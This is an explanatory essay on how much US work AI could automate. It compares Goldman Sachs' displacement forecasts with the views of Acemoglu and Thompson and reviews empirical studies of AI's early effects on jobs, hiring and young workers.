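Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, argues that the effect on workers depends on whether AI takes over the expert or the routine part of a job. He gave two examples on a Goldman Sachs podcast in mid-2026. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the routes, so many more people could do the work. Pay fell and the number of drivers rose. Spell-checking software automated the routine part of proofreading and left the harder work of judging structure and argument. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more.

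Navigation doesn't fully explain the taxi example, since ride-hailing apps also made it easier to find passengers. But the argument doesn't depend on that example. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks and find that computers automated routine tasks in both occupations but affected jobs and pay in the two occupations in opposite ways.

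If Thompson is right, two occupations with an exposure of 30% could be affected in opposite ways. The bank's baseline assumed that AI could do work only up to level 4, which in many professional jobs is the easier part. That would suggest fewer but better-paid professionals. As AI becomes able to do the harder parts too, it could instead open some professions to less expert workers and push pay down. But Thompson's argument is about partly automated jobs, and he expects jobs that AI can do almost entirely to disappear.

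### Is the work worth automating?

AI may also be able to do work that costs too much to automate. Nathan and Grimberg (2024), in *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs report, published an interview with the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who had reached a much lower figure than the bank's 25%. Acemoglu started from the exposure study by Eloundou and colleagues, which he used to estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks. He then took from a study of computer vision, by Thompson and others, the finding that only 23% of the tasks this technology could do would be cost-effective to automate within ten years:

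> Share of tasks affected within ten years = 19.9% × 23% = 4.6%

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses this calculation in a model where the gain in GDP depends on the share of tasks AI affects and the average saving on each. The adjustment for cost accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the two estimates of exposure, 4.6% and 25%.

The adjustment is also the weakest step. The 23% may be too low for generative AI, because a single language model can do many kinds of work, while computer vision often needs a system built for a particular workplace. The estimates also differ in period, since Acemoglu's is for the next ten years and the bank's is for full adoption, whenever that comes. Acemoglu said the disagreement was more about timing than about what the technology could eventually do.

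Joseph Briggs, who co-wrote the 2023 report, replied in the same issue. He agreed that many exposed tasks were not cost-effective to automate and might not become so within ten years. But he expected costs to fall, as they had for earlier technologies, and said that fully automating the exposed tasks could save several thousand dollars per worker per year. He therefore expected AI to eventually automate far more than 4.6% of tasks.

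Briggs also faulted Acemoglu for leaving out workers moving into other jobs and the creation of new tasks. Both affect growth and what happens to displaced workers, but they don't determine how much existing work AI will do. Briggs cited a finding that 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu answered that new work depends on which technologies people choose to develop and is "not a law of nature". The bank's 2023 report gives his caution some support, because it reproduces research finding that technology created work about as fast as it displaced workers in the first half of the post-war period, but displaced workers faster than it created work from the 1980s on.

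Later evidence on running costs supports Briggs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of using a language model of a given ability may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Even the slowest of these rates would cut the cost by about 97% in three years.

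Automation costs more than the price of the model. Thompson pointed out on the podcast that an AI system needs access to the right information, which may include private records such as a patient's medical history, and that a system reliable enough for exacting work can be expensive to run. He expects large businesses to automate well before small ones.

Usage data shows that in early 2026 people still used AI for much less than it could do. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, combined Eloundou and colleagues' ratings with records of how people used the company's Claude models. By those ratings, a language model could in principle speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but the recorded use of Claude covered only 33%. The 33% figure excludes other companies' models, so it understates total AI use.

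### Goldman Sachs' later forecasts of displacement

Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) forecast that 6–7% of US workers would be displaced if businesses adopted AI widely, with a range of 3–14% under different assumptions. This does not confirm the 7% from 2023, which was the share of workers in occupations with an exposure of at least 50%. Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong, quoted in Fortune (2026), said they derived the later figure from a forecast 15% rise in productivity and the historical link between such rises and job loss.

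The later figure depends partly on the 2023 estimate. The 15% productivity gain behind it appears to be the original forecast of about 1.5 percentage points a year, added up over ten years, and that forecast already assumed that AI would displace 7% of workers. This assumption probably has little effect on the later figure. Without it, the productivity gain would have been about 12%. At the rate the economists used in 2026, a loss of 0.5–0.6% of jobs for each 1% gain in productivity, that would still imply displacement of 6–7%. The exposure estimate matters more, because the productivity forecast depends on how much work AI can do.

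In June 2026, Briggs raised the figure to about 9%, or 15 million workers over ten years. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), the new method works roughly like this:

> Displaced share of workers = productivity gain × job-loss response = 15% × 0.5 to 0.6 = 7.5% to 9%

PYMNTS gave the bank's figure as "over 9%", slightly above what this arithmetic allows, perhaps because of rounding. The figure rose because the economists now looked at the flow of workers out of their jobs instead of the number of unemployed people. The 15% productivity gain from AI stayed the same. A worker who loses one job and soon finds another adds to the flow but has little effect on unemployment.

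| Date | US estimate | How the economists reached it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7% substituted | Workers in occupations with at least 50% exposure |
| August 2025 | 6–7% displaced | 15% productivity gain and past effects on unemployment |
| June 2026 | About 9% displaced | 15% productivity gain and past flows out of jobs |

Briggs expects new jobs to absorb the displaced workers in the long run, although the PYMNTS headline says that AI will "eliminate" 15 million jobs. If the losses are spread over ten years and most of those workers find new jobs within a year, he expects AI to add less than 1 percentage point to the unemployment rate at its peak. On the podcast, he said that the US economy already destroys about 29 million jobs a year and creates about 30 million. Fifteen million over ten years would add about 5% to the yearly losses. The main uncertainty is whether new jobs would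 appear quickly enough, and Acemoglu, on the same podcast, was less confident that they would. He expected a net loss of less than 2–4% of jobs within five years, and larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies kept investing mainly in replacing workers. His figures can't be compared directly with the bank's 9%, because only his account for new jobs.

The losses may also come in bursts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Briggs's finding that automation has eliminated jobs mostly during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. Employment in them fell an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point rise in national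 unemployment.

This finding comes from only a few recessions, and AI might spread differently from earlier technologies. But if the finding holds, small job losses in a growing economy are weak evidence that displacement will stay small. Briggs now expects slower hiring to reduce employment by 3%, on top of displacement of up to 9%.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Employment data cannot refute the claim that AI could do a quarter of US work, because Hatzius and colleagues gave no date for it and did not forecast when employers would act on it. A fall in employment wouldn't prove the claim either, since employers can cut jobs for many other reasons. The data is a better test of whether exposure predicts who loses work, and of the later forecasts, which cover about ten years.

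It is still early to judge even those forecasts. The 2023 growth forecast starts its ten-year period around the time half of businesses have adopted generative AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25% of US workplaces used AI of any kind by late 2026. Using AI for something is also much less than automating a quarter of the work.

In August 2025, the bank's economists found no significant correlation between AI exposure and job growth, unemployment, job-finding rates, layoffs, hours or pay. They did see slower employment growth in some fields, such as graphic design and call centres. In April 2026, Peng estimated that AI had reduced US job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year. This net figure includes a gain of about 9,000 a month in occupations where AI helped workers and an implied loss of about 25,000 a month elsewhere.

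By mid-2026, Briggs estimated AI's drag on employment at 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, mostly in a few fields such as technology, management consulting and graphic design. The forecast displacement of 15 million workers over ten years would average 125,000 a month. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the drag measures only the effect on total employment, and many displaced workers would find other jobs. Still, AI's effect on the job market in 2026 looks small compared with the forecast.

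In December 2026, Dong and Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. But it could be too high if some companies blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. AI has also created jobs. The economists estimated that data centre building had raised construction employment 319,000 above its usual trend, although this work ends when the buildings are finished.

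The December report also found a statistically significant link between higher AI adoption and weaker job growth outside manufacturing. The earlier tests used exposure, or what AI could do, while this one compared industries by how much they had adopted AI, so it does not directly reverse the August 2025 result.

Massenkoff and McCrory tested this question independently of Goldman Sachs, though not of the AI industry. In March 2026, they published a measure of exposure that gave full weight to tasks people had automated with Claude and half weight to tasks in which Claude only assisted. They used a large US government survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% whose occupations had no measured exposure. They also checked whether the gap had changed since ChatGPT's release.

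They found a small increase in unemployment among exposed workers, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, so it rules out a sharp rise but could miss a small one. It could also miss young people who never found a first job, because the survey may not record an occupation for them.

Massenkoff and McCrory found a 14% fall since 2022 in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations. The result was barely significant, and some of those who weren't hired may have taken other jobs or gone back to school. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found a 16% relative fall in employment for the same age group in exposed occupations, with the largest changes where AI automated work instead of assisting with it. Employment among experienced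 workers remained stable.

Some of the link between exposure and employment may predate generative AI. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) tracks US employment from 2012 and finds that occupations with higher scores on Eloundou and colleagues' exposure measure were already growing more slowly before 2022. Someone who simply compares exposed and unexposed occupations could therefore mistake an older trend for an effect of AI.

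Danish records avoid part of this problem because they allow each firm to be compared with its own earlier path. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further behind its previous trend than employment at firms that hadn't adopted AI. The whole gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, at firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time workers. The gap was largest in exposed occupations, but the firms were too small to affect Denmark's total employment. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so some of the gap could still reflect other changes they were making.

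The type of AI may also matter. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) studied AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He estimated each US company's exposure from how closely its share price moved with weekly agent use, then compared this with 34.8 million job advertisements. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in advertised jobs over the next six months. After accounting for agents, he found no significant link with general AI use. The lower growth was concentrated in less senior jobs, which fits the weaker hiring of young workers.
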